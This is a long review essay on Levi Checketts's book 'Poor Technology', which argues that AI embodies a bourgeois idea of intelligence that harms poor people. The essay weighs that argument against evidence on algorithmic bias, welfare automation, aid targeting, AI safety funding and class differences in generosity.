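# Levi Checketts's "Poor Technology: Artificial Intelligence and the Experience of Poverty"

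## The book, its author and its argument in outline

*Poor Technology: Artificial Intelligence and the Experience of Poverty* (2024) is a work of Catholic social ethics by Levi Checketts, who teaches religion and philosophy at Hong Kong Baptist University. The theologian Cristina Traina (2026) observes in *Book Reviews* that writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) generally ask how to use existing AI morally. Checketts instead asks whose idea of intelligence the engineers set out to build, and answers that it was the idea of financially comfortable people. He thinks this is bad for everyone else, especially poor people, because a society that prizes one kind of intelligence tends to think less of those who seem to lack it.

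Fortress Press, a Lutheran publisher in the United States, dates the hardcover to 23 January 2024 and lists it at 281 pages, to which Traina adds xxxvi pages of front matter. The Australian bookseller Woodslane lists 2 January and 285 pages. The book opens with a preface ("The Importance of Stories") and an introduction ("Better Living through Smarter Technology"), followed by five chapters: "Mind Like a Machine", "Frankenstein and Other Monsters", "The Money Printer", "The View from the Bottom" and "Making and Breaking Poor Machines". It ends with a conclusion, "The Tyranny of Rationality". Traina treats the first three chapters as preparation and the last two as the heart of the book.

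### How Checketts came to write it

Checketts calls the book "very much autobiographical" in *The Story of Levi Checketts*, an interview for AI and Faith, a multi-faith network that discusses the ethics of AI. He grew up in a poor Latter-day Saint family that never starved but had no money for doctors' visits, new clothes or fresh food. He went to college on full financial aid, and how easily his classmates spent money shocked him. He became a Catholic there, and in his final year he took a course on the Catholic Worker movement. Dorothy Day and Peter Maurin founded the movement in the 1930s to live alongside the poor and campaign with them.

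The course left him wondering why poor Americans would side against what looked like their own interests. To Day and Maurin it was obvious that unions, welfare programmes and regulation helped the working poor, but Checketts's own family tended to oppose all three.

He could not see how to study the question, so he set it aside and wrote a doctorate on the ethics of new technologies at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, finishing in January 2018. The question came up again when he taught business ethics at one college with many lower-income students and at another with richer ones. These were probably Holy Names University in Oakland and Saint Mary's College of California, where his CV from about 2020 lists courses called "Ethics at Work" and "Business Ethics". The CV also lists a 2018 article on automation and Catholic teaching about labour, and a place on a collective bargaining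 team at Holy Names in 2017, so he seems to have come to disagree with his family, at least about unions.

The book began as a talk. On 30 January 2020 Checketts spoke on a panel at a one-day conference in New York (the programme is Union Theological Seminary's *Artificial Intelligence*) under the title "Idolatry and AI". As he recalled in Living Lutheran's *AI and the image of God*, he told the audience that talk about AI often breaks the two great commandments, to love God and to love one's neighbour. Some Silicon Valley engineers were describing AI as a new god, and one enthusiast had started a church, Way of the Future, to worship it. Checketts called that idolatry and argued that it also affects how people see their neighbours. Christians believe that God made human beings in God's image, so anyone who puts AI in God's place ends up with AI as the model of a dignified person.

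In that talk, Checketts singled out neurodivergent people as the group most at risk. Two years later, he made poor people his main focus in *Artificial Intelligence and the Marginalization of the Poor* (2022), a 25-page article in the *Journal of Moral Theology*. He wrote that AI programmers "tend to see intelligence as what they have", and contrasted this view with the experience of poverty in rich countries.

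This change of subject is important because any single standard of intelligence will leave somebody out, so the general objection works as well for small children or people with dementia as it does for the poor. To make it an objection specifically on behalf of the poor, Checketts has to show that poor people think in a way of their own, which is a much bolder claim.

Checketts's position as a witness to poverty is awkward. He told AI and Faith that education separates a person from the way the poor often think, and he has had a lot of education. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Professor CHECKETTS Levi Mahonri* lists him as an assistant professor. U.S. Catholic's *Levi Checketts* adds that he is associate director of the university's Centre for Applied Ethics and co-editor in chief of *Techné*, a journal of the philosophy of technology. It also says he leads an Asian research group on AI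 for the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education. In the book he describes his task as thinking "as poor while also speaking to the bourgeoisie", and Traina reports that he admits the task is impossible.

### Terms from Catholic thought and from AI

Catholic social teaching is the body of papal and church documents on work, property, poverty and justice that begins with Pope Leo XIII in 1891. Pauline's *AI and Catholic Social Teaching*, a guide for church leaders and lay people, follows the US bishops in sorting it into seven themes, including the dignity of work and the option for the poor and vulnerable. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical (a formal letter on doctrine or morals), *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI, as WNYC's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI* reports. Checketts wrote his book before Leo XIV became pope.

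The preferential option for the poor is the principle that the needs and perspective of the poor come first in moral judgment. "Option" here means a commitment that everyone is obliged to make. People often remember only the part about needs. For example, an article in the Catholic Review applies the principle to AI through the question of whether the benefits of knowledge and automation reach the poor. Checketts shares that concern but emphasizes perspective. He wants poor people's own way of seeing things to count in deciding what a good technology would be.

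Checketts draws on liberation theology, a movement from Latin America that interprets Christian faith from the perspective of the oppressed and seeks their liberation. He draws particularly on the Jesuit theologian Jon Sobrino. But he complains that even liberation theologians write about the poor rather than from their perspective.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human intellectual ability. The mathematician Mayla Boguslav, who reviewed the book in AI and Faith's *How do we help a broken world?*, notes that Checketts uses "AI" and "AGI" interchangeably. The distinction matters because an objection to machines that supposedly think like people does not automatically apply to a program that sorts benefit claims. Checketts himself doubts that anyone will achieve AGI, because he thinks that care, wonder and wisdom are not quantities. His argument does not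 depend on this doubt, since people may treat a machine as an intelligent human whether or not it is one, and in his view they already do so with chatbots.

### The argument

Checketts surrounds his argument with a good deal of history, film and memoir. Without them it comes to five steps.

1. The AI field measures intelligence by its makers' own kind of calculation. People talk of "human level" intelligence, Checketts says, but the term is very hard to pin down, and a mathematical standard that comes from the programmers fills the gap. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a church document on AI, describes one goal of the technology as imitating the human intelligence that designed it. Checketts's question is which humans. He makes this case in chapters 1 and 2.

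2. That standard serves the interests of the wealthy. Chapter 3 is a Marxist analysis. Well-off developers profit from the market and want to reduce the need for labour, and on Traina's account of the chapter this aim biases calculations that pass for neutral. Checketts calls the outlook of such people "bourgeois", the Marxist term for the property-owning and professional classes and their values.

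3. Poor people reason differently, because they must survive. Someone who has to get through the week will care less about a long-term payoff than someone with savings does, and will reach different conclusions about what makes a decision intelligent. Checketts speaks of the epistemology of a social class, meaning its account of what counts as knowledge and good reasoning, and chapter 4 describes the one he finds among the poor.

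4. If moral worth follows intelligence so defined, the poor rank below machines. Checketts thinks the "if" is a live one. Many people now discuss whether AI should have equal treatment with human beings, and when he asks on what grounds, the answer he tends to hear is its intelligence.

5. The option for the poor therefore requires judging AI from their standpoint. In Living Lutheran he turns this into a rule of thumb, which is to ask who benefits. Where it is not clear that the poor gain, he wants Christians to pause. Where others gain at poor people's expense he wants resistance, and where a technology leaves the poor worse off still he calls for "drastic steps of change". Chapter 5 goes further and imagines an AI that poor people would help to fund, research, train and deploy.

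The claims about programmers, the wealthy and how poor people reason are factual, and evidence could overturn any of them. The claim about moral worth is a conditional, which Checketts states more mildly than his publisher does. In its description of the book, Fortress Press warns of "relegating poor people to nonhuman status". In the AI and Faith interview, Checketts mainly fears that once people take what AI does as the measure of what is morally valuable, they will find it easier to justify policies that disadvantage and isolate the poor. He is less worried that people will start treating the poor the way they treat old computers. His milder version is easier to believe but harder to test, because governments wrote harsh welfare rules long before chatbots existed.

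The last step depends less on the earlier ones than its "therefore" suggests. A Catholic who accepts the option for the poor already has to judge every technology from the standpoint of the poor, including payday-loan apps and motorways, and would have to do so even if programmers had a perfectly fair idea of intelligence. The earlier steps give a reason to think that AI is a special case. If they failed, Catholics would still have this general duty, which predates computers, but the book would lose most of what is new in it.

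Checketts also makes two complaints that do not depend on the theory of intelligence or anything else in the numbered steps. One is that automated decisions already hurt poor people, for instance in policing and in the hunt for welfare fraud. The other is that people find it easier to treat an AI as a person than to recognise the humanity of the poor around them, because engineers design AI to suit our fantasies and real people are messier.

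### Reception

The book has had warm notices, but few reviews in scholarly journals. The four endorsements on Fortress Press's page for the book count least, because publishers collect endorsements to sell books. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, calls the book "a forceful provocation to contemporary AI narratives". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, values its focus on poor people's experiences, which he thinks other studies of AI often miss. The other two endorsers are Timothy Clancy, a Jesuit philosopher at Gonzaga University, and Sophia Park, professor emerita at Holy Names. Park is a friend of Checketts and had pressed him, before he wrote the book, to make his own voice clearer.

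Boguslav's review covers the book chapter by chapter, with page references. Its verdict is "highly recommend", and it contains almost no criticism. Boguslav also conducted the AI and Faith interview, and AI and Faith's *Levi Checketts* lists Checketts as a contributing fellow of the network, so the venue was friendly to him.

Scholarly journals took about two years to respond. Veltman's two-page *Book Review* (2026) appeared in *Missiology*, a journal about Christian mission. The review's title mistakenly marks Checketts as an editor, with "(ed)" after his name, though he wrote the whole book. An essay in the Jesuit magazine *America* quotes Checketts to support its own claim that AI perpetuates and speeds up inequalities it did not create.

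Traina's largely favourable review appeared in January 2026 in the *Journal of Moral Theology*, which had already published Checketts's article on the poor. Traina, who teaches at Fordham University, finds the book readable and full of detail, calls its footnotes "a gift to scholars", and recommends it for graduate seminars. The review describes the first two chapters, on the history of AI and the values implicit in it, as "excellent explainers". Traina has reservations about the theology and asks whether some poor people might hold bourgeois values themselves.

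## What the AI field counts as intelligence, and who gains from it

### Thought as calculation

The two chapters that Traina calls excellent explainers follow the idea that thinking is calculation through the history of computing. Checketts had already sketched this history in *Artificial Intelligence and the Marginalization of the Poor*, starting with the seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. Leibniz supposed that logical thought turns inputs into predictable outputs. If so, a machine that held an "alphabet of human thoughts" could process ideas as a mind does.

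The theory of such a machine came in the twentieth century. The American engineer Claude Shannon showed how to reduce information to strings of ones and zeros, and the British mathematician Alan Turing showed that one kind of machine could simulate all the others. In 1950 Turing also proposed a test of whether a computer thinks. As The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* describes it, an interrogator questions a hidden entity and must decide from the answers alone whether it is a person or a machine. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in animals and machines), treated everything as information, including people, whom he called "patterns that perpetuate themselves".

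Boguslav explains in her account of chapter 1 that a mathematical mind seems like something engineers could build if people also believe that human beings are machines. In 1955 Shannon, John McCarthy and two others proposed a research project on building such a mind. They offered the "conjecture" that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The linguist Bender (2026) objects that calling this a conjecture let them avoid supporting it or defining their terms.

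Checketts borrows two criticisms of this tradition. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers had inherited Plato's picture of reason, in which judging a situation means calculating with pure forms. Dreyfus thought that people instead take in a situation as a whole and rely on rules of thumb, so a program filled with facts would fail. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld argued that this picture of reason was typical of wealthy, able-bodied, heterosexual white men. Checketts uses Herzfeld's criticism to move from philosophy to social class.

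Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day, which engineers wrote by hand as facts and rules. Checketts credits him with encouraging researchers to turn to machine learning and neural networks, but that shift makes the history a poorer guide to today's AI. Traina reports that Checketts accuses the field of enshrining a "deductive method" of producing knowledge, but language models do not deduce from first principles. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of rules of thumb, and running on arithmetic does not make their output deductive. To show that current systems have a class bias, Checketts needs evidence about their data and their goals.

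Checketts has some evidence for his claim about the field's goals. He told Living Lutheran that Western countries have for about a century tied intelligence closely to generating wealth. OpenAI's 2018 charter fits this very well, since it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Raising a child at home or looking after a sick neighbour would count for little under that definition. But in *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart found that definitions of AGI carry diverse and incompatible values. This supports Checketts's view that the definitions are not neutral, but counts against his view that the field has a single standard.

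### What machines can now do

Some of what Checketts wrote about AI's limits is out of date. In the 2022 article he said that no AI had clearly passed the Turing test or the Winograd schema test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun such as "it" refers to. The claim about the Winograd test was already doubtful when he wrote it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models had exceeded 90% accuracy on the test by 2019. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote that paper, also helped to write the web page that Checketts cites for the test.

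A language model later passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat by text with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the human. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona.

Checketts also wrote that, for the most part, nobody was training AI to do things that people could not already do. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, was already a large exception. He later told AI and Faith that he considered its announcement a "deeply important moment", much more so than DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Others have followed. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers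 using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

None of this has impressed Checketts much. When OpenAI likened GPT-5 to a team of experts with doctorates in August 2025, he wrote on Bluesky that people who do not understand the limits of their own understanding are easily dazzled. His doubt about AGI rests on the book's view, as Traina reports it, that cybernetic logic by definition cannot produce humanlike general intelligence. In the AI and Faith interview, he adds that language, culture and history give people understandings of the world that software cannot fully translate.

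The phrase "by definition" is too strong. Engineers can train a system to write a tactful letter without a formula for tact, so the fact that nobody can quantify tact does little to show that AI can't produce it. Checketts can reply that writing such a letter is not the same as caring about the person who gets it, and no test score will refute that. But that reply is about inner experience rather than what the system can do.

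His moral argument does not need the claim and would be stronger without it. If AGI is possible, a machine really could have more of the quality by which a society ranks its members, and anyone who ties worth to intelligence would have a harder time defending the poor. AI's progress does weaken the 2022 article's more specific prediction that AI "as currently designed" would be unable to articulate the intelligence of the poor, which people can test because it depends on what the systems can do.

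### The profit argument

Chapter 3 moves from how engineers think to who pays them. Wages cut into profit, so companies will pay for machines that let them employ fewer people or get more out of each one. Developers who want to sell to these companies, and who often own shares themselves, build such machines. "Efficient" comes to mean using less labour, and the software reports its results in numbers that look neutral.

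Suppose a company buys call-centre software and tells the developers to shorten the average call. Even if the software measures call length perfectly, it will rate a call poorly when the caller needs twenty minutes to explain a problem, because the company chose that measure and the caller had no say.

Karl Marx argued that factory machinery is a way of producing "relative surplus value", the extra value an employer gains when workers need less of the day to produce the equivalent of their own wages, leaving more of the day's output for the employer. Pasquinelli (2026) applies this argument to AI in *Vectors for Workers*.

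Checketts also draws on Marx when he calls AGI "a fetish of fetishes" and the fantasy of the capitalist class, because it "converts all real information to numbers" (p. 80, quoted by Boguslav). Marx used "fetish" for something that people make and then treat as if it had powers of its own. A coat in a shop seems to have a price just as it has a colour, and the shopper does not see the people who sewed it. Money takes this further by turning every kind of work into an amount of the same thing. Checketts seems to mean that AGI would take it as far as it can go, by turning thinking itself into something a company could own, apparently without any thinkers. Kirk, in *The Fetish of Autonomy*, makes a similar complaint about companies that present AI as free of human labour when it depends on a great deal of it.

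I find the profit argument more convincing than the history of ideas, because it doesn't depend on Leibniz. But it proves less than Checketts wants. We can predict what a company will buy from its motive to cut wages, but we can't infer from that motive that the software contains a rich person's theory of knowledge. The founders also didn't all side with employers. In 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, to warn that automatic factories would put people out of work.

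The argument also assumes that well-off people automate the jobs of poorer ones. Language models are unusually good at programming and office work, so developers are now automating their own jobs too. Shaw's *When AI Meets Poverty* cites a World Economic Forum projection that 92 million jobs will disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million will appear, provided that retraining keeps up. A warehouse worker with no savings to live on would struggle to retrain.

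### Harm to Black people and to the poor

The best-known case in chapter 2 is about race. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". In Boguslav's account, face-recognition software classed African American faces as chimpanzees. But BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* describes a general photo app that tagged pictures automatically, and quotes a Google spokesperson calling the company "appalled and genuinely sorry". The mention of chimpanzees may come from the aftermath, when Google blocked the words "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" from searches, as Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported.

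Two former Google employees said in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) that the error happened because the company had trained the system on too few photos of Black people and had not asked enough employees to try it before the launch. The case supports Checketts's general point that developers build for people like themselves, but it isn't evidence about class, since the man in the photo was a software developer.

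In 2019 Google tried to improve face recognition on its Android phones by collecting more scans of people with dark skin. According to The New York Times, its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing". The case involves class as well as race, because in trying to fix a racial gap in its data, the company apparently ended up using people who needed money.

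Indiana's welfare system is a much more direct example of harm to the poor. Checketts takes it from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who made it one of the three cases in *Automating Inequality* (2018). In 2006 the state hired IBM and a partner company to modernise how it decided who could get benefits. The contract was for ten years and $1.3 billion (Indiana Office of Court Services, *State v. International Business Machines Corp*, 2016). The plan replaced face-to-face decisions by caseworkers with online applications and call centres (Eubanks, *caseworkers vs computers*, 2013). Governor Mitch Daniels said it would improve services and save taxpayers money.

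The Nation reports that by 2009 more than a million residents had lost or failed to get food stamps, cash benefits or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Denials were up 54% on the previous three years, although the country was in recession and the federal government had relaxed its rules for food stamps. Eubanks told NPR about one of those residents, Omega Young, who rang her local office to say she was in hospital. The state cut off her benefits anyway for "failure to cooperate", and she could no longer afford her medicine or rent. She died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day.

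Daniels cancelled the contract that year and called the plan a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice". The state and IBM sued each other. The trial judge, David Dreyer, blamed both "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition" and ruled that Indiana had not proved a serious enough breach (Law360, 2012). The Indiana Supreme Court (2016) reversed him on that point, and in 2019 it let stand an award of $125 million to the state.

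Checketts's explanation is that human officials can show compassion, which a society anxious about welfare fraud sees as a liability. He adds that claimants cannot appeal to an automated system as they can to a social worker. Young's case supports him, because a person who took her call and had the power to act could have saved her benefits. But the Indiana system was mostly forms, call centres and rules, and building it required no theory of machine intelligence. Daniels had also called the older caseworker system "broken". Eubanks herself grants that online applications can at their best spare people the judgment and stigma that come with a caseworker. The case is strong evidence against taking discretion away from officials to save money, but it is rather weak evidence about AI.

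Predictive policing comes closer to what Checketts has in mind, because the software learns from past data. He told AI and Faith that algorithms for predicting where crimes will happen, or who will reoffend, tend to repeat old biases. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, tested this by running the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that people of different races used drugs at about the same rate, but the police records came mostly from a few poor and largely non-white districts, so the algorithm would have kept sending officers back there. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and low-income households would also have been targeted disproportionately.

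Lum and Isaac simulated the patrols, so they did not measure effects on anyone in Oakland. They did show how the bias can get in without anyone thinking badly of the poor. Police record crime where they patrol, the software treats those records as a map of crime, and the new patrols produce more records of the same kind.

### Measured bias

Discussing language models, Checketts told Living Lutheran that AI is "inherently programmed to communicate in an anti-poor manner" because developers train it on the language and logic that schools teach as marks of the upper classes.

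The best test I know of is about medical advice. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, half of them real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions with the same medical details. One version left out the patient's social position, and the others added a label such as "high income", "low income" or "unhoused". The models gave more than 1.7 million answers.

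The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI significantly more often for patients labeled high-income. For patients labeled low-income or middle-income, they often recommended only basic tests or none. Only the label had changed, so it must have caused the difference. This is a bias against the poor, and it could leave an illness undiagnosed.

But the models also sent homeless patients to urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessment more often than the doctors' baseline called for, which looks more like stereotyping than neglect. Middle-income patients also got fewer scans, which does not fit a simple division between the bourgeois and the poor. The study leaves open whether the models talk in an "anti-poor manner", because the researchers varied who the patient was but not how the patient spoke.

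Rada Mihalcea, who directs the University of Michigan's AI Laboratory, told Shaw that widely used models linking pictures to words similarly do worse on images from lower-income settings. She blames this partly on the fact that "most AI is built by people who have never experienced poverty", a view very close to Checketts's. But she and her colleagues treat the gap as fixable with better data and poor people's help in the design, and if they succeed, "inherently" will be wrong.

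### AI that finds poor people in order to help them

Checketts told AI and Faith that it is harder to name ways AI has helped the poor, because for-profit companies develop it and want a high return. His examples of AI that helps are European Union projects on factory safety, crop yields and aid for the elderly. *Mapping Poverty Challenges to AI-driven Solutions*, a white paper from the University of Michigan AI Laboratory, proposes other uses, such as predicting which households are about to face eviction.

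A better example dates from 2020, four years before the book came out. The government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest citizens during the COVID-19 pandemic, but had no register of who they were. Researchers surveyed a sample of people about their living standards, then trained a model to recognise signs of poverty, such as patterns of calls, in mobile phone records. The government and the charity GiveDirectly used the model's predictions to choose whom to pay, and sent the money by phone.

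In *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) found that the phone model would have missed 4 to 21% fewer poor people than the alternative the government was considering, paying people in the poorest areas or in certain occupations. It would have missed 9 to 35% more than a full national register, which Togo did not have. In a later study in Bangladesh, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) similarly found that household surveys identified the poor more accurately, but that phone data cost less and could give better value in very large programmes.

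The Togo model was as mathematical as anything in Checketts's history, and it reduced poor people to numbers as thoroughly as Indiana's system did. It helped them because the people in charge used it to identify need. So the goal seems to matter more than the calculation, which supports the argument about profit and weakens the one about epistemology. Checketts could fairly reply that the poor did not design the system, that it could not identify anyone without a phone, and that few poor people could have worked out why they were rejected.

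### Charity for AI safety

Checketts's list of wrongs on page 81 includes "the charitable giving directed toward 'AI safety' instead of poverty alleviation". AI safety here means research and policy work to prevent advanced AI from causing disasters. The complaint is easy to check roughly.

McAleese (2023) estimates in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* that Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder of AI safety, spent about $46 million on it in 2023. Giving USA, the standard annual estimate of American donations, put gifts to human services charities, which include food banks and homeless shelters, at about $89 billion for the same year, more than 1,900 times as much. Other donors fund AI safety too, and not all human services money goes to the poor, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

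The complaint is stronger within a single budget, where money spent on one cause can't go to another. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, spends mostly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It also gives to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save and improve lives in poor countries, such as malaria nets. It set aside $350 million for these charities in 2022 and cut that to $100 million in 2023. Most of the $250 million difference cannot have gone to AI safety, because the whole AI safety budget was less than $50 million. Even after the cut, the GiveWell charities got more than twice as much as AI safety.

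Open Philanthropy defends funding both as "worldview diversification", a term its co-founder Holden Karnofsky used in a 2016 essay. Karnofsky argued that because reasonable people disagree about how to weigh a fairly certain benefit to people alive now against a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, a large donor should put serious money behind each view. Funders of AI safety also argue that a catastrophe would kill the poor along with everyone else. That is true if the risk is real, but under Checketts's rule of asking who benefits, a donor would still have to explain why a family without a malaria net should wait.

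## How poverty shapes a person's thinking

In chapter 4 Checketts defines poverty as "scarcity or insecurity of necessary resources" (p. 92). The definition sets no income threshold, and insecurity alone is enough to meet it. It therefore covers a family that eats well enough but would lose its home if the car broke down, as well as someone who does not know where the next meal will come from. Boguslav's review for AI and Faith lists the four features Checketts uses to describe such lives (p. 97): lack of resources, cultivated tastes, a survival mentality and economic consciousness. The last is roughly an awareness of one's class and the shame that goes with it.

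Checketts had worked out most of this two years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence and the Marginalization of the Poor*, drawing on sociology and his own childhood in "first-world poverty". He warned that he had never experienced how race, gender, disability or addiction can make poverty harder, and he called his account of poverty a "nearly meaningless generalization".

### The four features

The simplest way poverty shapes a person's thinking is through a lack of resources. Poor people have less money, worse food, fewer opportunities and no safety net when something goes wrong. Checketts lists the effects on the body and the mind, including stunted growth, chronic illness, anxiety and fatigue.

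Checketts draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people learn their tastes from the class they grow up in. On Checketts's reading, the upper classes seek out what is new, while poor people often come to like what is cheap and showy, such as salty processed food, films with expensive special effects, and religion that promises good things to those who endure. People also use taste to look down on each other. Checketts's example is the rock band Nickelback, which has had many hits but is also one of the most hated bands. He thinks the rich also shape what the poor like. For example, Jeff Foxworthy, who became famous for jokes about being a "redneck", is the son of an IBM executive.

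Some of these tastes do people no good. Checketts says that poor people buy cheap, low-quality goods and spend more of their spare money on treats than on investments. He thinks such choices look irrational only if one ignores how people grew up and what they can afford.

Checketts's account centres on the survival mentality. A poor person, he writes, "makes choices in desperation", in "survival" mode rather than "ideal choice" mode. He cites Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that the destitute could starve slowly, kill themselves quickly or steal, and that nobody should be surprised when most of them stole. Checketts thinks the need to survive also explains why poor people are generous, since they can survive by helping each other as well as by taking from each other.

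Checketts adds in the book that property crime rises with economic inequality but violent crime does not (p. 120). The claim about violent crime is doubtful, because Fajnzylber, Lederman and Loayza (2002), in *Inequality and Violent Crime*, compared countries and found more homicide and robbery where incomes were more unequal.

The last effect of poverty on a person's thinking is shame. In the western United States, where Checketts grew up, many people believe that the market rewards hard work and that anyone who stays poor must therefore be lazy. Poor people who accept this see themselves as only temporarily poor. They try to pass as middle class, and they resent other poor people instead of uniting with them. Passing is hard because even the best outfit from Walmart looks cheap, while torn jeans can look chic on someone with the right manner.

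### Parasite

Checketts thinks *Parasite* (2019), Bong Joon-ho's film about two South Korean families, shows all of this at once. The Kims live in a semi-basement flat and have barely enough money to live on. They trick the wealthy Parks into hiring them, and their need to survive justifies forgery, sabotage and even assault. The Parks' food, drink and living space tempt them. They learn to dress for the Parks' house but cannot get rid of the basement smell, which marks them as poor. They admire the Parks but treat the workers they push out of their jobs as vermin.

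The film illustrates shame well, but it is an awkward example of a separate way of reasoning, because the Kims are excellent planners. They work out what each of the Parks wants and get rid of the driver and the housekeeper one at a time. The father later tells his son that the only plan that never fails is no plan, which fits the survival mentality much better. But he says this after a flood has wrecked their home, so he seems to have learned it from bad luck.

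### The chooser that AI researchers want

Checketts contrasts poor people with the kind of mind he thinks AI researchers are trying to build, one that makes ideal choices, ignores social pressure and always takes the option with the best mathematically predicted outcome. He writes that such a machine would never fall victim to a payday loan or a pyramid scheme. It would not develop tastes that work against its interests, feel ashamed of its class or share the solidarity that poor people can feel with each other.

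Lack of resources fits this model almost completely. Suppose a monthly bus pass costs $60 and a single ride costs $2. A cleaner who takes 44 rides a month has $20 to last until Friday, so she buys single tickets. If this happens every week, she pays $88 over the month, which is $28 more than the pass. Any competent optimiser given her $20 limit would make the same choice, though someone with savings might call it a mistake. The survival mentality is similar, since a program can easily give this week's rent more weight than next year's savings.

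Taste fits the model less well, because the model takes a person's preferences as given and ignores where they came from. Shame fits it least. A mother who turns down free school meals to hide her family's poverty gives up something she needs because of what other people would think, which a chooser immune to social pressure would never do.

Rich people also care what others think, and Bourdieu argued that every class learns its tastes, so the ideal chooser doesn't describe anybody. Checketts comes close to saying this in *IA e a experiência da pobreza* (2024), a lecture for a Brazilian institute. He argues that the logic of mathematical efficiency is not a human logic and that, whatever economists think about selfish rational actors, people often help others out of pure altruism. This contrasts people with machines, but his argument needs a contrast between poor people and rich people.

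The psychologists Dacher Keltner, Michael Kraus and Paul Piff hold that people from lower classes have "fundamentally different ways of thinking about the world", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Class as Culture*. All three worked on the main study Checketts cites as evidence of the generosity of the poor.

### Are poor people more generous?

Checketts brings up generosity to stop readers from concluding that desperation makes people vicious. He says the poor tend to be more virtuous than everyone else. He relies on *Having less, giving more* (Piff, Kraus and colleagues, 2010), which reports four experiments with between 81 and 155 people each. Lower-class participants gave a stranger more points in a game where one player decides how to share them out. They favoured giving a higher share of one's salary to charity, and they trusted a stranger with more points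 in a second game. They also gave more of their time to help a lab partner who had arrived late.

Stamos and colleagues (2020) ran two preregistered replications with larger samples and did not find the effect that Piff and colleagues had reported. One replication closely copied the sharing game with students in California.

Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*, used large representative surveys, some with more than 30,000 people, and mostly found the opposite. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger share of their income. They also volunteered more, helped more in everyday situations and trusted strangers more.

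Korndörfer and colleagues also explain why charity statistics can make the poor look more generous than the rich. Among American households that gave anything in 2007, those on low incomes gave 4.3% of their income and the richest gave 2.1%. But these figures leave out households that gave nothing, and poor households are less likely to give. If, for example, a quarter of poor households and three quarters of rich ones gave at those rates, the averages across all households would be about 1.1% for the poor and 1.6% for the rich.

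*Social class and prosociality* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), the largest test so far, combined 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more generous and helpful, with a correlation of 0.065. Class therefore accounts for less than half of one percent of the differences in how generous and helpful people are, far too little to call either class more virtuous. The small difference between classes mostly disappeared in private, where the correlation fell to 0.016.

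Checketts has a better defence than the Piff study in his claim that poor people are more likely to give directly to needy people near them than to charities. Surveys of charitable donations would miss much of that giving. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, reanalysed 245 studies from the same collection. They found that working-class people were more prosocial relative to richer people when they dealt with the person in need face to face, and less so when helping required spending money. Their explanation is that people who cannot pay for repairs or childcare have to rely on each other, and come to see themselves as connected to others.

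This is close to what Checketts believes, but it blurs his contrast between poor people and calculating machines. He insists that poor people's generosity comes from empathy and is not a "rational self-interested" move. Yet *Having less, giving more* hypothesized that lower-class people attend to the welfare of others as a way of adapting to hostile surroundings. In a summary of the study, Frank Flynn of the Stanford Graduate School of Business suggests that helping others may ensure that one's own needs get met in hard times. People can help a neighbour out of real sympathy and still serve their own interests by doing so.

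### Does scarcity change how people decide?

The best-known study of how poverty affects thinking is *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013) by Anandi Mani, Sendhil Mullainathan, Eldar Shafir and Jiaying Zhao. They asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine a car repair that cost either about $150 or about $1,500, then tested their reasoning and self-control. Poorer shoppers did about as well as richer ones after thinking about the cheap repair, but much worse after thinking about the expensive one. The researchers also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in India before the harvest, when money was short, and again afterward, when the same farmers did better. They concluded that worrying about money takes up attention that people need for other things.

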